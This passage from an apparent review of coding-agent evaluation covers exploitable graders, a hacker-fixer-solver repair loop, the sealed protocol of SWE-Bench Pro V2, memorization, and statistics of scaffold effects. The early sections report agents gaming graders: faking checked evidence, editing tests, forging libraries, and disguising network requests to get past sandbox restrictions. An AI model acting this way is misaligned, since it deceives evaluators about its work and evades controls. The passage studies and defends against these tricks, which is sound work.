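Zhong, Segal and colleagues searched for weak graders by telling Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass each of 1,968 terminal tasks, drawn from five collections, without doing the work. The agents couldn't see the grader's code. A separate model read the passing trajectories and discarded those in which the agent had solved the task properly.

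The agents found a shortcut in 323 tasks, or 16%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found shortcuts in 13 of 89 tasks. One task required a virtual display that supported three screen resolutions. The agents found three independent ways to fake the evidence the grader checked for, so blocking one would have left the other two.

The 16% is the share of tasks with a known weakness, not the share of attempts that exploit one. An agent not told to look for shortcuts would use them less often, but stronger attackers might find weaknesses in more tasks.

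To repair the graders, the researchers used three AI agents in a loop:

1. A hacker tries to pass the task without solving it.
2. A fixer changes the grader so that it rejects the trick.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly with the new grader. If it fails, the loop undoes the change.

The loop then starts again, because the hacker often finds another weakness after one is fixed. The hacker can read the grader's code, which helps it find weaknesses that an ordinary agent would miss. Fixers can share repairs between tasks that use the same grading code.

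Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer, and stronger models then attacked the result. The table shows how often attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded and how often the grader accepted its honest attempts.

| Benchmark | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Attacks with a known trick as a hint | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Honest attempts accepted | 98% | 98% |
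| Terminal-Bench (77 tasks) | Attacks with a known trick as a hint | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench (77 tasks) | Attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench (77 tasks) | Honest attempts accepted | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench, a benchmark for fast graphics-processor code, was the easier case because all 100 tasks used the same grader, but the loop's final grader still rejected every honest attempt. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution didn't use a standard method that real agents rely on, so it kept passing when the fixer blocked that method. The 98% in the table comes from an extra repair made after the loop had finished.

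On Terminal-Bench, the repaired graders still accepted many fake solutions, and the pass rate for honest attempts fell by 11 percentage points. The repairs therefore do more harm than good when agents rarely take shortcuts. For example, if an agent makes 100 honest attempts and the old grader accepts 76, the new grader would accept about 65. The score becomes less accurate even though the grader is harder to fool. The loop is more useful for finding weaknesses that a person can then repair carefully.

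Some tasks also need a different environment. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside a container the grader can't tell whether the agent did this or just deleted the file.

### The locked protocol of SWE-Bench Pro V2

An evaluator's simplest defence is to tell the agent not to look for the answer. Poolside added such a rule to its prompts, and the model cheated less often but still cheated sometimes. Liu and Han also started with a rule in the prompt, then enforced it by restricting network access. An explicit rule is still worth having because, as Adams and colleagues argue, it removes the excuse that the instructions were unclear and makes it fair to penalise an agent that breaks it.

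Blocking individual sites also leaves gaps. After Poolside blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, other code hosts and package registries, which distribute software libraries. Registries are hard to close because agents often need them to install dependencies. Cursor's sealed setup still allowed access to selected registries, and Jain calls this a best-effort control. CAISI saw an agent install the newest release of a library and read the corrected code.

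Under V2's stricter rule, the agent's container can reach only the server that runs the model while the agent works. In one attempt, Gemini tried to disguise a request to a package server as traffic to the model, and the network restriction blocked it. The evaluator also turns off web tools that run outside the container, such as searches on the model provider's machines, because the restriction wouldn't stop them. The repository contains no later history.

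The second part of the protocol separates the agent from the grader. A common precaution is to keep the hidden tests out of the container until the agent has finished. Yang and colleagues do this and also restore any test files that the agent changed. If the test program then finds no tests to run, they record a failure. These steps defeat simple tampering. In CAISI's SWE-bench logs, several models edited test files, but the edits had no effect because the grader restored the files.

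Restoring the tests leaves the agent's other changes to the container in place. Dan and colleagues showed this with a scripted agent that fixed no code but replaced a program the grader relied on, and the original grader gave it full marks. V2 therefore saves the agent's changes to the project as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the container and runs the tests there. If the result differs from the one in the agent's container, V2 grades the patch twice more in fresh containers and takes the majority result from the three fresh containers, which reduces the influence of unreliable tests.

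Grading in a fresh container caught several solutions that depended on changes outside the patch. When Gemini, Opus 5 and Inkling couldn't download a library, they sometimes made a fake version or altered a stored copy. Their solutions then passed in the containers where they had worked but failed in clean ones.

The third part is an audit of patches and trajectories for forgeries that an agent has included in the patch, such as a large new folder that imitates a missing library. A clean container can't detect these because it installs whatever the patch contains. The audit is weaker than the first two parts because it depends on someone having anticipated the warning signs.

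Other evaluators can copy most of this protocol if the agent's result is a code change. It is harder to apply to Terminal-Bench, where the result may be an installed program or a running service. Evaluators then usually grade in the container the agent used and have to rely more on the grader's own checks. Even V2's separate comparison of three scaffolds graded attempts in the agent's container.

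### What isolation cannot catch

A model can pass a sealed task because it memorized the fix in training. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified and found that each could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instruction didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. Gui doesn't count such recall as cheating, but recall raises a score much as a leak does.

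OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, and no model produced a complete reference patch word for word. This is only limited reassurance about V2, which mostly tests newer systems. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that V2's projects and their fixes are older than the models it tests. Opus 5's 99.4% score shows that the system can produce patches that pass these tests without outside help, but not how many it would have found if it had never seen the projects.

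Tasks written after a model's training reduce this risk, but agents still need to be isolated. CAISI points out that an agent with internet access can find the answer to a new task even though the task wasn't in the model's training data. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on code for games, four of five systems retrieved the original source code when the researchers gave them network access.

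Isolation can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to ability. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time an agent uses it, so its search tools fail without a network. Liu and Han installed the program in advance to avoid this. They also dropped eight tasks because grading them required a public web service. V2 opens the network again during grading because the tests for 32 tasks download libraries. An evaluator should first run each scaffold on a few tasks in the sealed container and check that every tool works.

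A sealed test is also a poor guide to a product whose agents normally use the web. To measure such a product, a company can leave the network open and use tasks from private code with no published solutions. Jain gives this as a reason Cursor prefers its own benchmark. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for faults, so they have to trust the company's account of them. The sealed score is the better one to report for a public benchmark based on old fixes. The evaluator can publish an open-network score next to it, with the number of tasks that changed from fail to pass and from pass to fail.

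## Measuring the scaffold's effect on scores

An evaluator can measure a scaffold's effect by running one model on the same tasks in two scaffolds and comparing the pass rates. Published gaps range from almost nothing to nearly 48 points. The effect depends on the model, the tasks and the scaffolds, so gaps of such different sizes can all be real. But some of the smaller gaps are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same system.

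### Reruns as a yardstick

A clean comparison changes only the scaffold and keeps the model version, reasoning setting, tasks, machines and limits the same. Both systems attempt every task, so the evaluator can compare their results task by task and count the flips, which are tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other.

Some tasks switch between passing and failing even when nothing changes, so the evaluator also has to rerun each system unchanged. Liu and Han point out that almost all earlier comparisons lacked this control. They cite *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), in which the best and worst of ten unchanged runs on SWE-bench Verified were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, where the model chooses the most likely next token instead of choosing partly at random.

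If scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points. A new scaffold that scores two points higher in one run may therefore be no better than the old one. It also helps to alternate runs of the two scaffolds, because if one runs this week and the other next week, a change in server speed can look like an effect of the scaffold.

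### Flips and the paired test

Suppose that, out of *n* tasks, *b* pass only with scaffold A and *c* pass only with scaffold B. The difference in pass rate is (*b* − *c*) / *n*, because tasks with the same outcome in both runs cancel out. If neither scaffold is better, each task with different outcomes is equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the probability that *b* + *c* fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as *b* to *c*.

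In the scaffold study for SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found 23 flips between Pi and OpenCode with Kimi K3. OpenCode alone solved 17 of these tasks and Pi alone solved 6. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 3% of the time. This is weak evidence of a difference because the study made nine such comparisons. Even if the scaffolds were equally good in all nine, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one result with a probability below 5%. With Inkling, the split between the same scaffolds was 66 to 18, which would almost never happen by chance.

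The flips also give the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. If *f* is the flip rate, meaning the share of tasks that flip, then

standard error ≈ √(*f* / *n*)

If 13% of tasks flip between pass and fail, the standard error of the score difference is 5.4 points for 45 tasks and 1.7 points for 445. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold only if the difference is at least about 2.8 standard errors, which is 4.8 points for 445 tasks. Liu and Han got 5.2 points using the exact test and a flip rate of 14%.

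With 45 tasks, only about six flip, which is too few for the approximation to be accurate. The exact test needs at least six flips to reach significance, even if they all favour one scaffold. Liu and Han calculate that the chance of detecting a difference is therefore at most 62%, and that a difference of 12.9 points is detectable only half the time. The 62% maximum assumes that 14% of tasks flip. A scaffold that changed the score by 25 points would flip at least 25% of tasks, and its effect would usually be detectable with 45 tasks.

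Repeated runs reduce the error further. Detecting a 2-point difference four times out of five takes about 2,550 attempts with each scaffold, or roughly six runs of 445 tasks. Ten runs of 45 tasks give about the same precision as one run of 445, but only for the score on those 45 tasks.

### What equal flip rates can rule out

Comparing flips between scaffolds with flips between reruns shows whether two scaffolds are good at different tasks. Suppose a task passes with probability *p* in scaffold A and *q* in scaffold B. Two runs of A disagree on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two runs of B with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and a run of each with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two rerun probabilities from the last one leaves

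extra flips = (*p* − *q*)²

averaged over the tasks. If a scaffold swap flips no more tasks than a rerun, then few tasks can have very different chances of passing in the two scaffolds.

This comparison squares the differences in pass probability, so small ones almost disappear. A scaffold that makes every task 5 points more likely to pass raises the score by 5 points but the flip rate by only 0.25 points. A scaffold that turns 5% of the tasks from certain failures into certain passes raises both by 5 points. Equal flip rates therefore don't establish that two scaffolds score the same, and the evaluator still needs the paired difference and its error.

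### The case for large effects

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that on long tasks the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice of model does when the models are about equally capable. A model receives only the information the scaffold gives it, so its ability to recover from a mistake depends heavily on the scaffold's feedback.

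They tested this by running three models with each of three scaffolds, twice, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The minimal scaffold kept the whole conversation and had no retries or checks. The improved scaffold compressed older parts of the conversation, used shorter tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The full scaffold also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state after an error.

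| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, and changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

The gain from the minimal to the full scaffold is probably real, since all three models show it. The ratio is much less informative, because Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and built scaffolds ranging from bare to elaborate. The limits were also tight, at 50 steps per task and 4,096 tokens per response, and attempts in the minimal scaffold often ran out of steps after reaching a plausible fix.

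The paper also counts six cases, out of a possible nine, in which two models swap places when the scaffold changes. Three of the six depend on a half-point lead, which is one attempt in 200. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one task, although at a 13% flip rate they would typically differ by three or four. Zhang and colleagues don't publish flip rates that might explain such close agreement.

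They also collect larger gaps from public leaderboards. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, and o4-mini's scores in the same two scaffolds were nearly 48 points apart. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 33.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex. Gaps this wide are hard to explain by noise, but both papers treat leaderboard data as observational because the entries can differ in more than the scaffold. A tight time limit can also contribute. Buchanan and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between Codex and Terminus-2 with GPT 5.4, which closed when they allowed more time.

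Two controlled studies found large gaps for particular models. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, such as updating records and preparing reports, and gave partial credit. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Liu and Han quote a spread of 23.8 points across six scaffolds, apparently from an earlier version.

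Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open-source scaffold. Goose has no tool for reading text files, but the model kept calling one, while other models used the shell instead. These calls occurred on only 33 of the 261 tasks that Yao and colleagues inspected, so they can't explain the whole gap. In other attempts, the model worked out what to do but never wrote the required files.

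The other study, *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), used 350 bug fixes in eight programming languages. Its first version ran two models once in each of five scaffolds and found a gap of 27.4 points between scaffolds with Qwen 3.6-flash. The current version runs three models three times in each of seven scaffolds, and the largest gap is 24.3 points, again with Qwen 3.6-flash. At a 13% flip rate, the average of three runs of 350 tasks has a standard error of about 1 point, so noise can't explain a gap of that size.

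The same study shows how much a score can depend on the adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to the benchmark. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, scored 19.3% with GLM 5.1 when a simple adapter had the model write its patch as text in its final answer. Many of these patches had wrong line numbers or formatting and could not be applied. A fuller adapter let the model edit the files and then exported the changes itself, which raised the score to 71.2%. The paper's first version reported a similar jump, from 19.1% to 73.4%. An evaluator who had tried only the simple adapter could have concluded that OpenClaw was bad at coding.

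### The case for small effects

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, and four of the models on about 445 other tasks from the benchmark. They gave all three scaffolds the same step limit but left most other settings at the developers' defaults. They reran every model in at least one scaffold and five models in all three.

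The table shows the differences on the larger set in percentage points, with 90% intervals in brackets. A positive number means the first scaffold did better. The comparisons for Opus 5.5 cover 391 tasks.

| Model | Claude Code vs mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code vs OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent vs OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
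| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

Eight of the twelve intervals exclude a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. The other four involve OpenCode with a Qwen model, and one of them is for the deficit whose most likely explanation is cut-off responses. The average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across the four models differ by only 0.2 points.

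A single run can mislead even on 445 tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points in the first run and by 3.4 in the second. The second lead was statistically significant, even after a correction for testing three pairs of scaffolds. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant. The estimates from the two runs are compatible, since each has a standard error of about 1.3 points, but someone with only the second run would have reported an effect of the scaffold.

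On the 45 hard tasks, swapping the scaffold flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as a rerun, while changing the model flipped 26%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, swaps flipped 7% to 8% of tasks and reruns flipped 6% to 8%. It is therefore unlikely that each scaffold has a large group of tasks that only it can solve. Smaller effects are still possible. Even if swaps flipped only half a percentage point more tasks than reruns, the chance of passing a given task could typically differ by 7 points between scaffolds.

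The agents' edits support the same conclusion. Liu and Han compared which files two attempts at the same task had edited, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 when the scaffold was swapped and 0.74 when the model was swapped. They also looked at the twelve tasks that exactly one scaffold passed in each of two runs. The same scaffold passed both times on five tasks, and the passing scaffold changed on seven. That is about what chance would produce, but twelve tasks are too few to settle the question.

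In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models on 50 terminal tasks, once each in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. This is limited evidence that scaffold effects are small, because the 95% interval for the largest gap, OpenCode's 8-point lead over Goose, runs from 0 to 18 points. They also gave the three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt, which may have made them behave more alike than the versions people normally use.

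In the V2 study, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Dan and colleagues did not systematically rerun the systems, so they can't say how many of the changes in task outcomes between scaffolds were noise. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 passed at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold to help. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 45 in mini-SWE-agent, 45 in OpenCode and 41 in Pi.

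### Why the studies seem to disagree

The next table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold. For Liu and Han, it covers only the larger task set.

| Study | Models × scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per combination | Gap within a model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100 | 2 | 8.5 to 13.0 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 274 | 1 | 5.0 to 39.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 × 7 | 350 | 3 | up to 24.3 |
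| Liu and Han | 4 × 3 | 391 or about 445 | 1 or 2 | 1.8 to 9.2 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 50 | 1 | 2 to 8 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 | 1 | 0.9 to 7.5 |

The ranges overlap more than the headline claims suggest, with gaps of 5 to 10 points appearing in both groups of studies. The very large gaps come from the most sensitive model in a study. The very small ones are often averages over several models, where one model's gains cancel another's losses.

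The gap between the best and worst scores also tends to grow with the number of scaffolds compared. Suppose seven scaffolds are equally good, each runs once on 274 tasks, and a rerun changes the result on 13% of them. Each score then has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the best and worst of the seven are typically about 4 points apart. Some of the 5.0 to 9.5 points in Yao and colleagues' study is probably this kind of noise, although scores with partial credit may vary less.

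Two weak scaffolds, Goose and Nanobot, also account for much of the spread in that study. Without them, the gap is at most 5.2 points for eight of the ten models. Most of the seven scaffolds in Zheng and colleagues' study are general-purpose agents that need an adapter to work on bug fixes, whereas Liu and Han tested three established coding tools. A team choosing among established coding tools should therefore expect smaller differences than one adapting a general-purpose agent.

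Tight limits can widen a gap between scores, and tasks that nearly every system solves can hide one. An evaluator should therefore also look separately at the tasks that some systems fail.

### When the effect depends on the model

Some scaffolds suit particular models. This is called an interaction, and it means that no single number describes the scaffold's effect. Yao and colleagues measure it by predicting each score from two averages:

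interaction = score − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

Kimi K3 averages 66.0 over the seven scaffolds, Claude Code averages 65.9 over the ten models, and the overall average is 65.0. Without an interaction between model and scaffold, Kimi K3 in Claude Code should score 66.0 + 65.9 − 65.0, or about 67. It scores 60.0, about 7 points lower.

Liu and Han found that which scaffold scored higher depended on the model. On the larger task set, OpenCode trailed mini-SWE-agent by 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B but led it by under 2 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode's lead with DeepSeek was 14 points. A scaffold comparison for one model may therefore not hold for another, or even for the same model on easier tasks.

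Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76), and *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) lists this among the main findings of earlier work. There are exceptions in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code but 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 passed between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four scaffolds. A strong model can apparently still do badly in a scaffold that another company built for its own models.

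Yao and colleagues also tested how much a team would gain by choosing a scaffold for each model. They picked the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then compared those choices with a single scaffold for all models on other tasks. Choosing per model raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points but barely changed the average score. A large reported difference between scaffolds can therefore lead to a much smaller gain on new tasks.

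### Why variance shares don't transfer

Some studies report the scaffold's effect as a share of the variance in outcomes. In the V2 study, differences between tasks explained about a third of the variance, the model explained 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%.

A share of 0.29% can still reflect an important difference between scaffolds, because shares of the variance in pass-or-fail outcomes are nearly always small. If one scaffold passes 47.5% of tasks and another 52.5%, a gap most evaluators would consider important, the scaffold explains only 0.25% of the variance. Most of the variance comes from some attempts passing and others failing within each scaffold.

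The shares also depend on which models are included. In the V2 study, Inkling averaged about 8 points below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Recalculating from the published scores without Inkling cuts the model's share from 2.65% to about 0.06%, and the scaffold's from 0.29% to about 0.03%. With the same scaffolds and tasks, the model then explains about twice as much as the scaffold instead of about nine times as much.

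Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, with far more variance between scaffolds than between models. They used nearly equal models and deliberately unequal scaffolds, while Dan and colleagues compared three finished scaffolds and included one clearly weaker model. Each ratio depends on the models and scaffolds compared, so neither shows whether the model or the scaffold matters more in general.

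Comparing ranges has a similar problem. Liu and Han cite Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. Twelve random draws from a bell curve span about 40% more than five on average, so part of that difference comes from the number of systems. Someone choosing a scaffold can learn more from the paired difference between scaffolds with the model they plan to use than from a range or a variance share.

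### Differences in cost

Scaffolds with similar pass rates can differ in cost by a factor of three or more. The table gives examples from three studies. The first row shows the cost per solved task in Chinese yuan, the second the cost of a full run in US dollars, and the third the average cost per task in US dollars.

| Study and model | Cheaper scaffold | More expensive scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, GLM-5.3-Flash | OpenCode: ¥1.36, passed 36 of 90 attempts | Claude Code: ¥4.28, passed 41 of 90 attempts |
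| Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Hermes Agent: $36, passed 81.7% | ZeroClaw: $99, passed 76.1% |
| Yao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenClaw: $0.32, full credit on 31.0% | Nanobot: $0.95, full credit on 24.8% |

In the last two rows, the more expensive scaffold also did worse, but this isn't always the case. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GenericAgent cost only $12 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but passed 71.5% of tasks, about 10 percentage points below Hermes Agent.

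The cost difference between scaffolds also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, Liu and Han's most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used nearly the same number in all three scaffolds.

Liu and Han trace the differences to the fixed instructions and tool descriptions in each prompt, how much old material the scaffold keeps, and how many steps the model takes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens even though it had the smallest fixed prompt, because the model took an average of 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

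Token counts can mislead when scaffolds record them differently. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. But by their figures, Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is implausibly low for an agent that resends its conversation every turn. Goose reported only a total, not separate input and output counts, and that total may be incomplete. By contrast, Yao and colleagues counted 249,000 tokens per task for Goose and 331,000 for OpenCode. Vats and Golev's ratio of 1.4 to 1.8 between OpenCode and OpenHands looks more credible.

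Prices complicate comparisons further, because providers charge less for input that the model has recently processed. The discounted price was 29% of the full price for GLM-5.3-Flash and 3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Evaluators should therefore publish separate token counts for new input, repeated input and output, so readers can apply their own prices.

A token budget can turn a difference in token use into a difference in score. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed about 83% of the larger task set in all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds. They then recalculated the scores as if every attempt that wrote more than about 7,900 tokens had failed. The score fell to 53.5% with Claude Code, 49.2% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. No agent ran under that budget, and an agent told about the limit might have written less. But a team that plans to cap tokens in its product should compare scaffolds under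 that cap.

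## Attributing a reported gain to model or scaffold

Companies often release a new model along with a newer version of their scaffold and publish one score, which readers compare with the old model's score in the old scaffold. To find out how much of the gain came from the model, an evaluator also needs to run the new model in the old scaffold and the old model in the new scaffold.

### Filling in the two-by-two table

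When a reported gain comes from comparing a new model in a new scaffold with an old model in an old scaffold, an evaluator also needs to test the new model in the old scaffold and the old model in the new one. All four systems need the same tasks, limits, grader and number of attempts.

Suppose a team switches from running Inkling in mini-SWE-agent to running GLM-5.3 in Pi, and reports that its score on SWE-Bench Pro V2 has risen from 89.9% to 96.6%. Both scores come from the scaffold study by Dan and colleagues.

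| | mini-SWE-agent (old) | Pi (new) | Effect of the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling (old) | 89.9% | 84.1% | −5.8 |
| GLM-5.3 (new) | 95.6% | 96.6% | +1.0 |
| Effect of the model | +5.7 | +12.5 | |

The interaction is 6.8 points, which is the difference between the two scaffold effects, 1.0 − (−5.8), and also between the two model effects, 12.5 − 5.7. If it were zero, each change would have the same effect regardless of which was made first.

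The evaluator also has to check which of these numbers exceed the noise between reruns. When GLM-5.3 moved from mini-SWE-agent to Pi, it gained 21 tasks and lost 15, so its 1.0-point gain could easily be chance. Inkling gained 27 and lost 64, which is unlikely to be chance. If the errors in the two scaffold effects are independent, these flips give the interaction a standard error of about 1.7 points, so an interaction of 6.8 points is very unlikely to be noise.

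A measured scaffold effect can also come partly from accidents of setup. Pi and OpenCode gave agents one copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, while the grader used another. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with the scaffold's copy and the grader then crashed. Two of these attempts were by GLM-5.3 in Pi, so the mismatch may have lowered its Pi score by up to 0.3 points.

### Two correct splits of the same gain

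The team's score rose by 6.7 points. Changing the model first would have raised the score by 5.7 points, and the new scaffold would then have added 1.0. Changing the scaffold first would have lowered the score by 5.8 points, and the new model would then have added 12.5.

Each split is useful for a different decision. The 1.0 is relevant to a team that has already chosen GLM-5.3 and is deciding whether to install Pi, while the 12.5 is relevant to a team that is committed to Pi and is deciding whether to replace Inkling.

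The interaction comes from the combination of model and scaffold, so neither split is uniquely right. Inkling does badly in Pi, but GLM-5.3 does not. One could credit GLM-5.3 for working adequately in Pi or Pi for suiting GLM-5.3, and the four scores are consistent with both.

The same problem can appear in a single task. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce results from published research code. In one task, the CORE-Agent scaffold had created data links that pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 left the links broken, searched the web for the results it was meant to reproduce, and submitted a number from a different experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 found the same fault, corrected the links and passed. GPT-5.4 would probably have passed if the scaffold had created the right links or the model had repaired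 them, so the failure can't be attributed to either one alone.

A common compromise is to average the two paths. This credits the model with (5.7 + 12.5) / 2 = 9.1 points and the scaffold with (1.0 − 5.8) / 2 = −2.4. These averages are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The rule assumes that both orders of change deserve equal weight, so each change gets half of the interaction.

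That is a convention, which the data cannot confirm. It also produces numbers that may not apply to any real decision. The −2.4 suggests that Pi is a slightly worse scaffold, but moving to Pi lowered Inkling's score by 5.8 points and left GLM-5.3's unchanged. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents handle constraints, reports a more extreme case. On one of its measures, moving from OpenCode to Cline (another open-source scaffold) lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's score by 27.7 points and raised Qwen-3.5-Flash's by 14.1. The average change, −6.8, is off by more than 20 points for both models.

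The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. GLM-5.3 passes nearly every task, so a change that makes tasks harder may lower its score by fewer percentage points than Inkling's. Comparing odds, the ratio of passes to failures, is one way to allow for this. Moving to Pi multiplied Inkling's odds by about 0.6. The same factor would have lowered GLM-5.3's score from 95.6% to 92.8%, a loss of 2.8 points compared with Inkling's 5.8. The 95% interval for GLM-5.3's actual change, −0.9 to +2.8 points, excludes a loss that large, so this ceiling explains only part of the interaction.

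### When some of the four scores are missing

With three of the four scores, an evaluator can calculate one path but not the interaction. In the example, an evaluator whose only extra run was GLM-5.3 in mini-SWE-agent would credit the model with 5.7 points, while one who ran Inkling in Pi instead would credit it with 12.5. If there is money for only one extra run, the choice should depend on the decision it will inform. A team that wants to know whether the new model alone would have been enough should run it in the old scaffold.

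Public leaderboards usually lack both of the extra scores needed to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds had run with only one model. If a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, it is impossible to tell from their scores how much each contributed. A statistical model will still produce an estimate for each, but the estimates depend largely on its assumptions.

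Bulut found that the scaffold accounted for 38% of the variation in ability between systems across all 166 runs. In the 35 runs where every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models, the scaffold's share was 14%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The smaller set allows a fairer split between model and scaffold but contains too few systems for a precise estimate.

Predicting a missing score isn't accurate enough either. Bulut held back 36 runs whose model and scaffold each appeared in the remaining runs, but never together, and predicted their scores. The predictions were off by 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 points when using the average of the same model's other runs. Both errors are larger than the gain in the Inkling example, so the evaluator has to run the missing system.

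Even when a leaderboard includes several combinations of model and scaffold, its data are observational. On SWE-bench Verified, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a difference of 99 tasks out of 500 between scaffolds for Claude Sonnet 4, but the teams chose their models and scaffolds together and put different amounts of work into them.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) avoids some of these problems by fitting one regression to scores on many benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. But the regression has no interaction term, so it estimates one effect for each scaffold across all models. It can't detect a case like Inkling's, where a scaffold hurts one model but not another.

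### Gains that appear without a new model

Changes to the evaluator's own setup can also raise a score. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the task environments and the token limits of its SWE-bench Verified runs. It reports that scores improved "significantly" but doesn't say by how much. A reader who compared a new model's score from March with an older model's score from January could have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for progress in models.

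Epoch AI handled the change well by giving the benchmark a new version number, rerunning the key models and removing the older results from its default graph. As long as the older scores remain available, readers can compare them with the reruns to see how the whole upgrade affected each of those models. They can't tell which of the three changes mattered, because Epoch AI made all three at once.

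On CORE-Bench, the apparent improvement from one model to the next can depend on the scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues ran three models in several scaffolds on a corrected set of 39 tasks, so each task is worth 2.6 points.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
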